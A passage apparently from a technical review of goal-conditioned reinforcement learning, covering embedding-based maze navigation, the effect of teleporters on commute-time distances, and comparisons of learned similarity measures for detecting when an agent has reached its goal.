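The advantage in large mazes comes mostly from the route through the clusters. In the large ant maze with short recordings, removing the route lowered success from 95% to 11%, while removing the short-range search lowered it only to 93%. With noisy recordings, removing the search lowered success from 90% to 43%, probably because the imitating policy was less reliable. The method uses the embedding for the route, the search and the policy's inputs.

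A symmetric distance such as commute time can mislead an agent in a maze with teleporters, which may send it to another part of the maze or to a place it can never leave. Averaging the two directions of travel puts entrances and exits close together in the embedding, so the agent goes towards a teleporter when its goal is near one. Shehmar and colleagues suggest replacing commute time with hitting time, which keeps the two directions separate.

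The poor result with two cubes has a different cause. Each extra cube adds nine numbers to the state, and the embedding describes the arrangement of everything at once, so identical movements of one cube may lie far apart if the other cube is resting in a different place. The agent then can't easily transfer what it learned in one arrangement to the other. Shehmar and colleagues propose separate representations for separate objects.

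ALPS's 26% in Scene and SpecWM's 77% measure different abilities. ALPS received the simulator's state and had to complete five predefined tasks, some of which involve several objects in sequence. SpecWM worked from images but only had to reach a state 25 steps away.

### Measuring success near the goal

An agent also needs to recognise when it has reached its goal. *Autonomous Learning from Success and Failure* (Zhang, Wurzberger and colleagues, 2025) uses a learned similarity for this. After each attempt, the agent treats its trajectory as a good example of how to reach the state where it ended up. It also compares that state with the original goal, and if the similarity is low, it becomes less likely to repeat those actions for that goal.

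They compared three similarities learned from trajectories, leaving the rest of the method the same:

- A classifier estimates whether two states are within n time steps of each other. Its negative pairs are more than n steps apart in one trajectory or come from different trajectories.
- A contrastive method called SimCLR-TT gives neighbouring states similar vectors and compares them by cosine.
- The program rescales a successor representation into a similarity score.

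In a world with four rooms, maps of each state's similarity to a fixed state showed that the classifier had learned where the walls were. SimCLR-TT also located the walls but gave some distant states high similarity scores. The successor representation captured the rooms but was less accurate near walls. The differences grew when the agent sensed its surroundings only with LiDAR, which measures the distance to obstacles in every direction. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the classifier is more robust when similar sensor readings don't imply nearby positions.

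This result applies to deciding whether an attempt succeeded, which requires the sharp boundary around the goal that the classifier learns. Planning from far away requires a score that keeps changing on the way to the goal, and a classifier for n = 5 gives almost the same output at 50 steps as at 500. The longer reach of the successor representation is therefore an advantage for planning, although it is a weakness for detecting success.

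The choice of negative pairs also affects which features the agent learns to use. In a driving task where the goal included stopping, a contrastive agent reached the right position but tended to neglect its speed. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to drawing negatives from other trajectories, because position alone is usually enough to tell those apart. In their method, the classifier also has to distinguish states within the same trajectory, and the agent learned to match both position and speed.

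When n was 5, the classifier depended little on which policy had collected the data. When n was 25, it classified a smaller region as close with trajectories from a random policy than with those from an optimal one, because random movement covers less ground in the same time. The agent still learned equally well with either value of n. All three similarities sometimes gave high scores to unrelated places with similar LiDAR readings. Zhang and colleagues suggest reducing this error by giving the model a memory of earlier observations.
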